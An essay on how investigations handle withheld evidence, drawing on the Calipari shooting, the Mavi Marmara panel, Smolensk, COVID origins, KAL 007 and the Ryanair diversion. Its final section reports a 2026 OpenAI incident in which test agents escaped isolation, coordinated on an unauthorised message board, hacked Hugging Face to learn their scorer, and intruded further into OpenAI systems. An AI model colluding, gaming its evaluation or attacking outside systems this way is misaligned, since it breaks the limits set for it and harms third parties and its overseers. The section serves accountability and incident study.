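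They therefore judged the soldiers' conduct differently. The US military announced that the death was not due to negligence, according to DVIDS's *Investigation Finds Italian Officer's Death a 'Tragic Accident'* (2005), and its investigators recommended no disciplinary action. The Italians blamed "stress" and the soldiers' inexperience, as JURIST's *Report on shooting of Italian agent [Government of Italy]* (2005) summarises. Italy also left open the possibility of going to court.

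The car's speed matters because it determines how long the soldiers had to decide. Suppose they first warned the car when it was 100 metres away. It would have reached them in 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h and in 8 seconds at 45 km/h. These figures are illustrative. To work out the real interval, investigators needed to know where each vehicle had stood and when the soldiers had reported what they saw.

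The Italian investigators complained that the Americans had moved the vehicles before anyone marked their positions, and that the unit had destroyed its duty logs. Both may have innocent explanations, since soldiers have good reason to clear a dangerous road quickly and a unit may discard its logs routinely. But the loss of this evidence left investigators relying heavily on the memories of the soldiers and the survivors, and each group had an interest in what the investigation concluded about the speed.

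It is also unclear whether the Italian investigators could question witnesses. The Washington Times (2005) reported an opposition politician's claim that they could only watch. He had a motive to embarrass his government, but if he was right, the Italians had no chance to test the soldiers' estimates of the car's speed.

The Pentagon also blacked out classified passages in the American report, but readers soon found that they could copy the hidden text from the electronic file. That text included soldiers' names and details of checkpoint procedure.

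Gianfranco Fini, Italy's foreign minister, said nobody could expect his government to sign a reconstruction that did not match "our own version of events". That is a poor standard for an inquiry, because a government's version should follow from the evidence. But separate reports were politically useful. Silvio Berlusconi, the prime minister, defended the Italian report in parliament while stressing good relations with Washington, according to an American embassy cable published in Scoop's *Iraq/Italy* (2005).

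Readers had to compare two documents to find out what the "numerous issues" were. The governments could have published one signed statement of the agreed facts and attached two analyses of the rest. Readers would then have seen easily that the dispute concerned a few seconds of driving and how the soldiers responded.

### The flotilla panel's decision rule

On 31 May 2010, Israeli forces boarded six ships that were trying to break Israel's naval blockade of Gaza, and killed nine passengers on one of them, the Mavi Marmara. The UN Secretary-General appointed a panel of four. Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, was the chair, and Álvaro Uribe, a former president of Colombia, was the vice-chair. Joseph Ciechanover represented Israel and Özdem Sanberk represented Turkey.

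The panel was supposed to work by consensus. If it could not reach consensus despite its best efforts, the chair and vice-chair, the two outsiders, could together settle any procedural issue, finding or recommendation. *Report of the Secretary-General’s Panel of Inquiry* (Palmer, Uribe and colleagues, 2011) explains that they used this power to adopt the report. Neither government could therefore veto a finding, but the two outsiders had to agree with each other.

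The rule could not improve the panel's evidence. Its members relied on the two countries' own investigations and could approach witnesses only through officials each government named. They read 93 statements attached to the Turkish report and excerpts from Israeli soldiers' statements, but heard none of these people in person. They wrote that the panel therefore "cannot make definitive findings either of fact or law" and could only give its view.

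The panel treated the nine deaths more carefully than most of the other questions. The two national reports largely agreed on the wounds. Seven of the dead had several gunshot wounds in critical parts of the body, and five had wounds that indicated shots from behind. Israel's representative told the panel that the fighting had been too chaotic to match particular soldiers' accounts to particular deaths. The panel concluded that Israel had given no satisfactory explanation for any of the nine deaths and called the loss of life unacceptable, but it did not accuse the soldiers of deliberate killing.

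In other passages, the panel identified questions it could not settle from the evidence. It could not decide whether shots from a helicopter had killed two passengers before the boarding began, as some witnesses said. It also could not establish how two Israeli soldiers had received gunshot wounds, although it saw some reason to believe that passengers had shot them.

Each national member added a statement. Ciechanover joined in adopting the report but disputed its view that the decision to board in that way was "excessive and unreasonable". He argued that the panel had given too little weight to Israel's warnings and the need for surprise, and that close-range wounds don't by themselves suggest wrongdoing in close combat. His point about range is fair, but he did not address the shots from behind. He also defended the treatment of passengers after the boarding and questioned the reliability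 of some of their statements.

Sanberk rejected four of the nine findings and six of the twelve recommendations, listing them by number. He objected mainly to the finding that the blockade was lawful. He cited an earlier UN human rights mission that had reached the opposite conclusion, and described the passengers as civilians who had resisted to protect themselves. He also considered it confirmed that at least some of the dead had been killed deliberately, a conclusion the panel did not reach.

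Judging by the statements, a unanimous report would have contained only two of the nine findings and left out nearly everything readers wanted to know. Sanberk rejected the findings on the blockade, the flotilla's recklessness, the two governments' intentions and the passengers' violence. Ciechanover objected to those on the boarding, the deaths and the later mistreatment of passengers. Neither disputed that the events should never have happened as they did, or that the flotilla was a non-governmental venture with people and ships from several countries.

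Adoption by the chair and vice-chair had its own weakness, because the summary lost some of the panel's caution. Palmer and colleagues wrote in the body of the report that there were "good grounds to believe" Israeli authorities had significantly mistreated passengers after the boarding, but the summary states the mistreatment as fact. It also states without qualification that the blockade complied with international law. It does explain that the panel was not a court and was not attributing legal responsibility, but it omits the warning that the panel could not make definitive findings.

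Critics also attacked the report's substance. Global Issues' *Flotilla Report Leaks, Turkey Expels Israeli Ambassador* (2011) calls it inconsistent to find that Israel had implemented the blockade lawfully but with excessive force. The two findings are compatible if "implementation" refers to how Israel declared and maintained the blockade, and "excessive force" refers to a single operation. The panel could have avoided the confusion by defining "implementation" in its summary.

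Palmer and Uribe had hoped to end the matter, but the report leaked and Turkey expelled Israel's ambassador. *Disappointment at the United Nations*, a commentary in the journal Insight Turkey, argues that publication strained relations further. A consensus text might have caused less anger, but it would have left the nine deaths largely unexamined.

### Poland's comments on the Smolensk crash

On 10 April 2010, a Polish air force Tu-154M crashed in fog while approaching Smolensk in western Russia, killing President Lech Kaczyński and 95 others. They were travelling to a ceremony for the victims of the Katyn massacre. It was a state flight, so the rules for civil accidents did not automatically apply, but both countries agreed to use Annex 13 for the technical investigation. Russia therefore led it, through the Interstate Aviation Committee (MAK).

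MAK sent Poland a draft on 20 October, and Poland used the full 60 days it had to comment. In its 148-page reply, *Uwagi Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej do projektu Raportu końcowego* (2010), Poland asked MAK to change the text or else append any comments it did not accept. The reply opens with a long table that pairs each Polish request for evidence with Russia's response. One request from June 2010 lists 77 items. Poland marked 53 of them "not received" and had received about ten others only in part.

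That total is less informative than it looks. Some items appear twice, and others are minor, such as the magnetic declination at the airfield (the angle between true and magnetic north). A few missing records mattered much more:

- **The Il-76 recordings.** A Russian Il-76 transport had tried twice to land at the same airfield shortly before the crash. Poland wanted its flight data, and Russia replied that the flight had no bearing on the accident.
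- **The test flight.** Five days after the crash, a Russian aircraft checked the airfield's radar and radio beacons. Poland did not accept the results that Russia presented and could not get the full record.
- **The radar video.** A recorder should have filmed the screen of the controller who guided aircraft on their final approach. Russia said that its technicians had found no recording on the cassette and had sent it for further tests. The controller had told investigators that he had checked the recorder and that it appeared to be working.

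Russia gave a security reason for much of the rest. In July 2010 it wrote that most of the requests fell under the defence ministry and involved restricted information, so other authorities would have to decide. This is plausible for data about a military airfield, but much less plausible for magnetic declination. Russia also said that Poles had visited the crash site, taken part in reading the recorders and attended interviews with airfield staff. Poland's own table confirms that it had copies of the aircraft's recorder data. Poland mainly lacked evidence about the Russian side of the accident.

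This gap affected a central finding. MAK said in its draft that the controllers had kept the crew informed of the aircraft's position as far as their equipment allowed. Poland replied that the landing controller had given incorrect positions on the glide path, the sloping line an aircraft follows down to the runway, and had been too late in ordering the crew to stop descending. The radar video might have shown whether the controller misread his screen or the screen displayed the wrong position.

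Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that most of the real causes were Polish but that there were Russian causes too, The Moscow Times (2010) reported. MAK's final report of 12 January 2011 nevertheless blamed the Polish side. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2018), MAK did not take Poland's comments into account in the final version.

Accounts differ on whether MAK appended the Polish comments to its report. The Polish aviation magazine Altair reported that MAK attached a document of about 150 pages containing the comments, while a HuffPost article said that MAK published the report without them. Both could be describing the same release if the comments came as a separate file. In that case, a reader could easily download the report and never see the objections.

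Poland then published its own report on 29 July 2011, so an arrangement meant to keep both views together ended with two reports. The Polish investigators found that Russian controllers had given incorrect and confusing instructions, but they assigned most of the blame to Polish officials and procedures. Their willingness to blame their own side makes their criticism of the controllers more credible. The Polish defence minister resigned the day the report was published, according to The Moscow Times (2011). MAK rejected the criticism of the controllers within days. Its lead investigator, Alexei Morozov, insisted that the guidance had been precise and that the radar and lights had worked normally, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Dismisses Accusations in Polish Air Crash Report*.

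Appended comments would work better if the lead investigator had to answer them. Editors of scientific journals commonly ask authors to answer each of a reviewer's objections by changing the text or explaining why they didn't. Under such a rule, MAK would have had to explain why it trusted the controllers' account without the radar video.

### Agreed wording on the origins of COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) and China tried to produce a single agreed text. In early 2021, a team of 17 international and 17 Chinese experts studied how the virus that causes COVID-19 first infected people. Their joint report, published that March, rated each of four explanations as "extremely unlikely", "unlikely", "possible", "likely" or "very likely".

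| Explanation | Rating in the joint report |
|---|---|
| Direct spread from an animal to people | Possible to likely |
| Spread through an intermediate animal | Likely to very likely |
| Spread through frozen food | Possible |
| Laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely |

The international experts had not seen all the data behind these ratings. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said that the team had asked for raw data on 174 patients from December 2019 and received only a summary. With the raw data, the team could have checked how doctors had identified the first cases and whether they had missed earlier ones. Chinese officials mainly cited patient privacy and national law rather than security, but investigators have the same difficulty wording the report whatever reason the holder gives for withholding data.

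On the day of publication, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had reported difficulty getting raw data. He did not think the team had examined the laboratory explanation extensively enough. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory explanation only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it. Readers could not have learned of this condition from the published rating.

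"Extremely unlikely" can mean that investigators searched thoroughly and found strong evidence against an explanation, or that they had little evidence either way and thought it improbable to begin with. Intelligence agencies report confidence separately from likelihood, and their high and low confidence roughly match these two cases. The joint report used a single scale for both likelihood and confidence, so its firmest rating went to an explanation that the team had barely been able to test.

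WHO's later advisory group, SAGO, handled the missing data more openly in its June 2025 report. It concluded that most of the available evidence supported spread from animals, but that it could not investigate or exclude a laboratory incident. It also listed what China had not shared, including hundreds of genetic sequences of the virus from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. The assessment of the laboratory explanation had changed mainly because SAGO no longer counted missing evidence against it.

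Four members of SAGO were still dissatisfied with this more careful text. One resigned and three asked for their names to be removed. Readers would have learned more if each had published a short statement explaining why, as Ciechanover and Sanberk did.

### How to state a limitation

Investigators often write that they "did not have access to all relevant information". This is nearly useless, because it is true of almost every investigation and doesn't tell readers which conclusions to doubt. An honest limitation answers five questions:

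1. What is the missing record? Investigators should give its type and the dates it covers.
2. Who holds it?
3. What reason did the holder give for withholding it?
4. Which finding does its absence affect?
5. What would the record have to show to change that finding?

Each of the cases above provides some of the answers. Poland's table lists the records and Russia's replies to each request, but rarely states what each record would have proved. The flotilla panel named the missing explanation, Israel's reason for not providing it, and the finding it affected. SAGO said that without laboratory records it could not exclude one explanation. Investigators leave the last question unanswered more often than the others.

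For the radar video at Smolensk, a complete limitation might read as follows:

In May 2010 Poland asked for the video of the landing controller's radar screen during the approach. Russia holds the cassette and says its technicians found no recording on it. Polish experts have not examined the cassette. A recording could change the finding that the controller misinformed the crew about their position. If it showed the aircraft on the glide path when he said it was there, the finding would be a radar error instead of a controller error.

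This passage shows that the video could not excuse the crew's decision to keep descending, because other evidence supports the finding about that decision. It contains no accusation that Russia lied about the cassette and no assumption that the video would support Poland.

Answering the fifth question also helps investigators decide which of their own complaints matter. If a withheld record could not plausibly change any finding, as with the magnetic declination, the request for it belongs in an appendix. If the record could easily reverse a finding, investigators should claim less certainty or make no finding at all. They may discover that they have been claiming a higher standard of proof than the evidence allows.

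The limitation belongs beside the finding it affects, and in the summary if the finding appears there. The flotilla report shows how easily a qualification in the body of a report can be left off the first page. Investigators can avoid this by writing the finding and its limitation as one sentence, such as "The controller gave incorrect positions, though without the radar video we cannot say why," so that the limitation is hard to cut by accident.

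A data holder may object that even naming a withheld record can reveal a secret sensor. Investigators can then describe the record more broadly, as "naval tracking data for the hour before the explosion", but they should not let the holder remove the statement that they lacked it. Members can agree at the start that the investigators who lacked the record will write this statement, and that the holder may check the wording for secrets and add a reply.

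## Reopening the case when the withheld data appear

When investigators write down which record is missing and what it would have to show, anyone who later obtains the record can check it against what they wrote. Usually nobody obtains it, but ICAO, the UN aviation agency, has twice reported on an incident without key data and then reported again after some of the evidence emerged. The incidents were the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983 and the diversion of a Ryanair flight to Minsk in 2021.

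### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 31 August 1983, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul refuelled at Anchorage and took off again with 269 people aboard. It soon drifted north of its route and over the next five hours crossed the Kamchatka Peninsula and Sakhalin Island, both Soviet territory. Near Sakhalin, a Soviet fighter pilot fired two missiles. At least one hit the plane, and everyone aboard died.

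The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release* recounts that Soviet officials claimed to have proof that the airliner was on an American spy mission. Investigators could have tested this claim with the aircraft's two recorders. The flight data recorder stored the aircraft's heading, and the voice recorder might reveal whether the crew knew where they were. Soviet divers retrieved both within about two months, but Moscow kept the recovery secret.

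ICAO's team therefore had neither recording when it reported at the end of 1983. It found no sign that the crew knew they were off course, and it left open more than one explanation for the deviation. One was that the crew had inadvertently flown almost the whole way on a constant magnetic heading. The autopilot would then have held one compass direction instead of following the inertial navigation system (INS), which calculates an aircraft's position from its own movements. Another was that someone had entered a starting longitude into the INS that was ten degrees off.

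Both mistakes would have taken the aircraft north of its route, but data from the flight recorder could distinguish them because they would have produced different headings. An aircraft in heading mode would have pointed the same way for five hours. One following an INS with the wrong starting point would still have made each programmed turn, but in the wrong place.

### Checking the tapes

In October 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin's government gave South Korean and American officials documents on the case. Later that year it gave South Korea a copy of the voice tape and the recorders' armoured containers, but not the original tapes. ICAO's Council, its governing body of member states, decided on 18 December to complete the 1983 investigation. On 8 January 1993, Russian officials handed over the original tapes in Paris in front of journalists and representatives of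 Japan, South Korea and the United States, according to ICAO (1993).

Russia promised in writing that the tapes were "original and unaltered". After nine years of concealment, nobody could rely on that promise alone, so investigators checked the tapes in several ways:

- **Custody.** A French government laboratory decoded the tapes under an arrangement dating from 1983. Experts from Russia and the other three states watched and took part, ICAO reported. The team also met three of the divers involved in the search and recovery.
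- **Physical damage.** Two marks on the voice tape were 1.15 inches apart, which ICAO matched to the distance between two heads in the recorder. On the data tape, ICAO found what looked like salt-water corrosion along 11.8 inches, consistent with the length that would have touched the metal hub of its reel.
- **The recorded signal.** The width and spacing of the tracks fitted the recorder's make. Technicians listened for changes in the electrical hum behind the voices, which splicing or re-recording could have disturbed.
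- **Outside records.** ICAO compared the crew's radio calls with the air traffic control tape from Tokyo, and their timing with the data recorder's log of when the crew pressed the transmit key.

The comparison with the Tokyo tape was especially valuable because Russia did not control it. The comparison could not directly verify cockpit conversation that the crew never broadcast, so confidence in those parts of the recording depended more on the physical checks. The team also obtained Soviet military tapes, which it played back with help from Canadian technicians, and an American intelligence transcript of the fighter pilots' radio calls.

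### What the recorders changed

In its *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation Regarding the Shooting Down* (1993), ICAO concluded that the aircraft had kept a constant magnetic heading from soon after take-off until the attack. Only the autopilot could have held the heading so steadily. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, an online collection, reproduces the main findings.

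| Question | 1983, without the recorders | 1993, with the recorders and Soviet tapes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the aircraft leave its route? | Several possible crew errors, including a constant heading and a wrong starting position | A constant heading, held by the autopilot | Narrowed |
| Did the crew know? | No sign that they did | Still no sign, with the voice recording available | Confirmed |
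| Did the navigation equipment fail? | No recorder data to check | No extensive failure before the attack | Settled |
| What did Soviet commanders think it was? | An intelligence aircraft | An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, though some doubt apparently remained | Confirmed, with more detail |
| Did Soviet forces call it by radio? | No Soviet command tapes to check | No attempt on the distress frequency or any other | Soviet account corrected |

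Even with the recorder data, investigators could not tell whether the crew had left the autopilot in heading mode or had switched it to the INS when the aircraft was already more than 7.5 nautical miles from its route, too far for the system to capture the route. They also could not determine whether the aircraft was inside Soviet airspace when the missile hit, or how far away the fighter was when its pilot fired his cannon and flashed his lights to attract attention. Without that distance, nobody can say whether the airliner's crew had a fair chance of noticing him.

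The release did not end the argument. According to *More Facts on Flight 007* in The Christian Science Monitor, a Russian report still treated the crew's navigation as the main cause and claimed that Soviet forces had made proper attempts at contact. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives also prints an unattributed "probable cause" that reads like the work of a Russian commission. According to that text, the crew may have chosen the route deliberately, since it lay within 15 nautical miles of the shortest path to Seoul and the crew had reported passing points they were nowhere near.

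Those false reports look bad, but a crew could have made them innocently if it relied on the INS for its reports and never checked that the autopilot was following it. The match with the shortest path is even weaker evidence, because an aircraft following that path would have had to change its magnetic heading, and this one didn't. The writers accept that the heading was constant and concede that they lack "exhaustive evidence" for their theory.

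### The email behind the Ryanair diversion

On 23 May 2021, Ryanair flight 4978 was flying over Belarus from Athens to Vilnius when a controller in Minsk told the pilots there was a bomb aboard and recommended that they land there. After they landed, searchers found no bomb, and Belarusian police arrested two passengers, the dissident journalist Raman Pratasevich and his partner, Sofia Sapega.

According to ICAO's *Event Involving Ryanair Flight FR4978 in Belarus Airspace on 23 May 2021* (2022), Belarus said that Minsk airport received an emailed threat at 09:25 UTC (12:25 in Minsk) and telephoned the control centre. Lithuania later obtained the Swiss email provider's records and passed them to ICAO. They contained only one email to Minsk airport, sent half an hour after the time Belarus gave.

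| Time (UTC) | Event | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 07:10 | A supervisor tells controllers that a Ryanair flight has a bomb aboard | The controller's testimony |
| 07:29 | The aircraft takes off from Athens | Flight records |
| 09:25 | A threat reaches Vilnius airport and, Belarus says, Minsk airport | Swiss records for Vilnius, a screenshot for Minsk |
| 09:26–09:27 | Minsk asks Ukrainian controllers to put the flight on a radio frequency of its own | Ukrainian transcript |
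| 09:28 | Minsk airport telephones the control centre | Belarusian statements |
| 09:30 | The controller warns the pilots | Radio transcript |
| 09:47 | The pilots declare an emergency and choose Minsk | Radio transcript |
| 09:56 | The sender emails Minsk airport | Swiss records |

The defence of the diversion depends on the 09:25 email. If it arrived, staff would have had to find it and pass on the warning within about five minutes, which is fast but possible, and ICAO accepted that the diversion could then be considered "a tenable option". Without that email, Minsk warned the pilots 26 minutes before anyone sent the airport a threat, so somebody there must have learned of the threat another way.

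During the flight, the Minsk controller told the pilots that the email had gone to several airports. This was true, but ICAO could not establish from the Belarusian statements how anyone in Minsk knew it. The other airports don't seem to have been the source. Staff in Vilnius found their copy the next morning, and staff in Sofia read theirs two days later. The emails to Athens and Kyiv never arrived, and Bucharest reported its copy only after a check in June.

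A server log would have shown whether any email reached Minsk airport at 09:25. Belarus said that the log no longer existed and that the airport's system overwrote emails after seven days. But ICAO's investigators had seen saved email files during their visit in August, three months after the flight. When they asked for copies, Belarus replied that the files were no longer available. The seven-day rule cannot explain why files that still existed in August were later unavailable. Belarus had also opened a criminal investigation on the day of the diversion, which should have given officials a reason to preserve the records.

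ICAO's first report, which Politico obtained in January 2022, concluded that the threat was deliberately false. FlightGlobal listed the missing evidence, including phone records and surveillance video, and noted that ICAO could not interview the controller. Belarus said he had not returned from summer leave and that it did not know where he was. Travel Weekly reported that investigators were "unable to attribute the commission of this act" to any person or state.

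### The controller's recordings

The controller had left Belarus. Poland announced in December 2021 that it had a direct witness, and ICAO interviewed him by video on 2 June 2022 with American help. He said that the head of the air navigation service entered the control room that morning with a stranger, whom he took for an officer of the KGB, the Belarusian security service. According to him, the supervisor told controllers about the bomb before the aircraft left Athens and more than two hours before the first email.

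The controller had also recorded the control room on his phone because he expected someone to destroy the official recordings. When the pilots asked where the threat had come from, the stranger described a mass mailing to airports. When they asked for the threat's colour code, which ranks its seriousness, the stranger replied, "let it be red". The controller told the pilots "they say code is red", hoping they would realise that someone was dictating his answers.

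These recordings support some of his claims better than others. The phone captured the same exchanges as the official radio transcript, which places the stranger's words at the right moment in the flight. ICAO did not describe testing the phone file in a laboratory, as was done with the Korean tapes. The published transcript starts at about 09:29, so the account of the 07:10 conversation depends on the controller's memory. Governments hostile to Belarus also helped him give his account, which is a reason to look for independent support.

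According to the Ukrainian transcript, Minsk asked for the separate frequency before the time Belarus itself gives for the airport's telephone call to the control centre. Other Minsk staff said the purpose was to test the frequency's range. The controller replied that its range was already known and that moving an aircraft for such a test was not normal practice.

A second recording, from 1 June 2021, captured a manager telling the controller and his supervisor to correct their written statements. He wanted the supervisor to write that the warning had come by mobile phone at about 09:28, and to remove a reference to the service phone. The manager called the changes insignificant and said they would fit the radio record better. The changes also made the call harder to check, since nobody recorded mobile calls. In ICAO's translation, he added that he would ask technicians to "remove it all",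 but the Russian verb can also mean retrieving recordings, so the remark is weak evidence that he planned to destroy anything.

In July 2022 ICAO's investigators reported that the testimony contradicted the Belarusian account and that a stranger in the control room had directed the false warning. They still could not verify whether the first email had arrived. The Council went further than the investigators, who had not identified the stranger, and condemned the Belarusian government for committing an act of unlawful interference (ICAO, 2022).

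The investigators also rejected the suspicion that a Belarusian fighter jet had intercepted or escorted the airliner. The jet had taken off during the diversion but was still 55 km away when the airliner landed.

### How withheld data come out

Political change led to the release of the Korean recorders because the new government in Moscow had less reason to protect the old one. Such change can produce originals and official cooperation, but investigators can't plan for it, and even a new government may move slowly. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992), a top-secret paper, reviewed the Soviet archives on the case in January 1992, nine months before the first release.

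A defector can come forward while the government that withheld the data is still in power. The Minsk controller's evidence changed the finding within 14 months of the flight. But defectors can describe only what they saw and supply only what they managed to copy. The controller could not provide the airport's server log, so ICAO still had no proof of what had reached the mailbox.

Leaked documents often arrive in fragments and without a record of who has handled them. For example, extracts from the minutes of Belgrade's Supreme Defence Council appeared in a Montenegrin book, and a reader can't tell from extracts what came before or after them. Investigators should ask the leaker for the whole file and an original to examine, but a leaker who fears arrest may refuse both.

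A court can name the records it wants and require someone to account for them, if the holder is within its reach. But Croatia resisted the Yugoslavia tribunal's orders for more than a year, and Russia never gave the Katyn decision to the European Court of Human Rights. Legal requests work better when someone else has a copy, so investigators who can't get a record from one state should find out who else received it. Lithuania got the Ryanair email records from Switzerland through a legal assistance request, and a freedom of information request in the United States produced the flight recorder data for China Eastern flight 5735.

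### How much two cases can show

ICAO's first report held up fairly well in both cases. Data from the recorders supported the first explanation ICAO listed in 1983, and the controller's evidence filled a gap in the January 2022 report without overturning its finding that the threat was false. But two successes are weak evidence of how reliable such reports usually are. If findings made without key data were right only half the time, both findings in a pair would still be right a quarter of the time.

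These cases are also not a random sample, because a report can be checked against the missing data only if the data appear, and they may be more likely to appear when they expose wrongdoing. The controller took risks because he thought he had witnessed something wrong. A navy that hides an innocent ship's track to protect its radar gives its officers no such reason to defect. The known cases may therefore make refusals look more incriminating than they usually are.

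A cautious report is also hard to prove wrong. In January 2022 ICAO did not say who was responsible, so the controller's evidence could not contradict it on that point. Anyone scoring many investigations would have to record how much each report concluded, as well as whether its findings held up against later evidence, because otherwise a commission that concluded nothing could get a perfect score.

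### Preparing to reopen a case

Investigators need evidence to be kept after the first report. The Tokyo tape was still available nine years later to test the Soviet recordings, whereas Belarus said it kept some airport video for only 30 days. Sometimes people lose evidence that would have helped them. Nobody pulled the voice recorder's circuit breaker after the Ryanair aircraft landed in Minsk, so it recorded over the pilots' discussion of whether to divert. Members should send preservation requests on the first day.

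Investigators also need a written list of what is missing. ICAO's instructions for the Ryanair investigation required one, and the Council extended the work in January 2022 partly to establish "missing facts", according to The Vibes (2022). By then the team already knew that it needed the controller's evidence and which parts of the Belarusian account it could test with that evidence.

Someone must have the authority to reopen the investigation. Under Annex 13, the state that investigated an accident must reopen the case when significant new evidence appears, but that state may be the one that withheld the evidence. ICAO's Council could act on the Korean case because ICAO's own staff had conducted the 1983 investigation. A small team then finished a report in about five months, with money or services from six governments (ICAO, 1993). A founding agreement could give a similar body a standing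 mandate, let any member ask it to reopen the case, and settle in advance who pays.

Investigators also need to handle late evidence carefully before interpreting it. CARC, Jordan's aviation regulator, advises reading both flight recorders at one facility, because each can help validate the other, and warns against copying the originals first. For digital files, investigators should get the originals and their metadata, not just a screenshot like the one Belarus provided. They should also check when a file was made, because even a genuine one can mislead. A Ryanair passenger filmed what appeared to be a fighter jet near the aircraft, but the video was taken after the flight had left Minsk that evening, when a Lithuanian jet was escorting it to Vilnius.

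Authentic records may still be incomplete. The tests on the Korean tapes could show that the recordings were authentic, but not whether Moscow had withheld other material from that night. Investigators should ask for an inventory with any late release and compare it with their original list of missing records.

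## Investigating inside an AI developer: OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) on hacking exercises. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Of these, about 700 then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked.

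Most of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers, which made the company the data holder. It let in three outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack, the terms the investigators accepted and the gaps in their data, so readers can judge how far to trust the findings.

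### The terms of the investigation

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what had OpenAI been using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the main steps of the attack, and in what order did they happen?
4. What reasoning did the agents produce, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal their actions?
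6. Did separate copies of the models work together, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises, contribute to the behaviour?

METR had already published a list of what such an investigation should cover, and the first six questions resemble items on it. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The agreement left out three other items on METR's list: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

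Adding ExploitGym to the inquiry while excluding training tilted it a little toward causes outside the model. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the investigators made the useful finding that agents with impossible exercises searched widely for ways to cheat. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took up each other's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's own account describes the main model as trained to be more persistent and more collaborative than many others, so the company published a possible cause that the outside investigators had no chance to test.

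OpenAI also chose the date range, 26 June to 13 July. Some accounts give 7 to 13 July, including Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation*, a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The difference matters little in practice because nearly all the transcripts, the records of individual agents' runs, came from 7 July or later.

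Each date had a reason. According to OpenAI, on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the internal software store that the agents later used as a message board, and the last significant attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Hugging Face also reported cutting off the intruders that day. But agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Metz and Stone add that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models had reached the open internet, and that the company now accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. A longer date range alone would not have brought OpenAI's conduct into the investigation, because all seven questions were about the agents and the test.

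The investigators accepted these limits before the public knew how much they excluded. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the investigators started work a week before OpenAI revealed more of the story in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Anyone negotiating similar terms should first ask the data holder what related incidents it already knows about, and get the answer in writing.

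### Six days on site

OpenAI first offered two days at its San Francisco headquarters and later invited the team back twice, for six days in all. The investigators could study the agents' logs only in those offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

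The investigators were never able to query HPIM, the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI uses the name as short for "highly-persistent internal model". The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Without access to the model, the investigators could not run experiments. They could otherwise have given it a solvable exercise and an impossible one and compared how often it tried to cheat, or removed the other agents to see whether it still attacked outside targets. METR had called for this kind of access in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The answer to the question about ExploitGym is therefore based on reading what the agents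 did, which is weaker evidence of a cause than changing one condition and watching the result.

The investigators did get far more data with each visit.

| Visit | Data available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, then some 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same data, about 285 transcripts in all, with more time to study them | Main types of message identified, but most of the attack activity missing from the transcripts |
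| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier ones, for a total of about 1,300 | Most messages matched to the agents that wrote them, and the order of events reconstructed |

The 1.2 million entries make up over 70,000 messages and files, because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it.

### What the wider data changed

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A search like that finds agents carrying out an attack, but it can easily miss agents that only did research or passed on instructions. An outsider can't tell how many agents it missed.

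On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but said they would go ahead with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting everything would have taken substantially longer. To measure the gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board on their second visit. They found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts.

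OpenAI checked the result and traced six of the same 15 messages to their authors. It then tried about 300 attack messages and traced 25% of them. Because its search had missed some matches, it estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. The margin of error for a sample of 300 is about five percentage points either way, so the transcripts were clearly missing most of the attack.

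OpenAI then collected every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address. This was a better selection rule because anyone can understand it and work out what it would leave out. The episode also counts in the company's favour, because the investigators had already offered to publish with a paragraph about missing data, and a company determined to hide the rest could have accepted.

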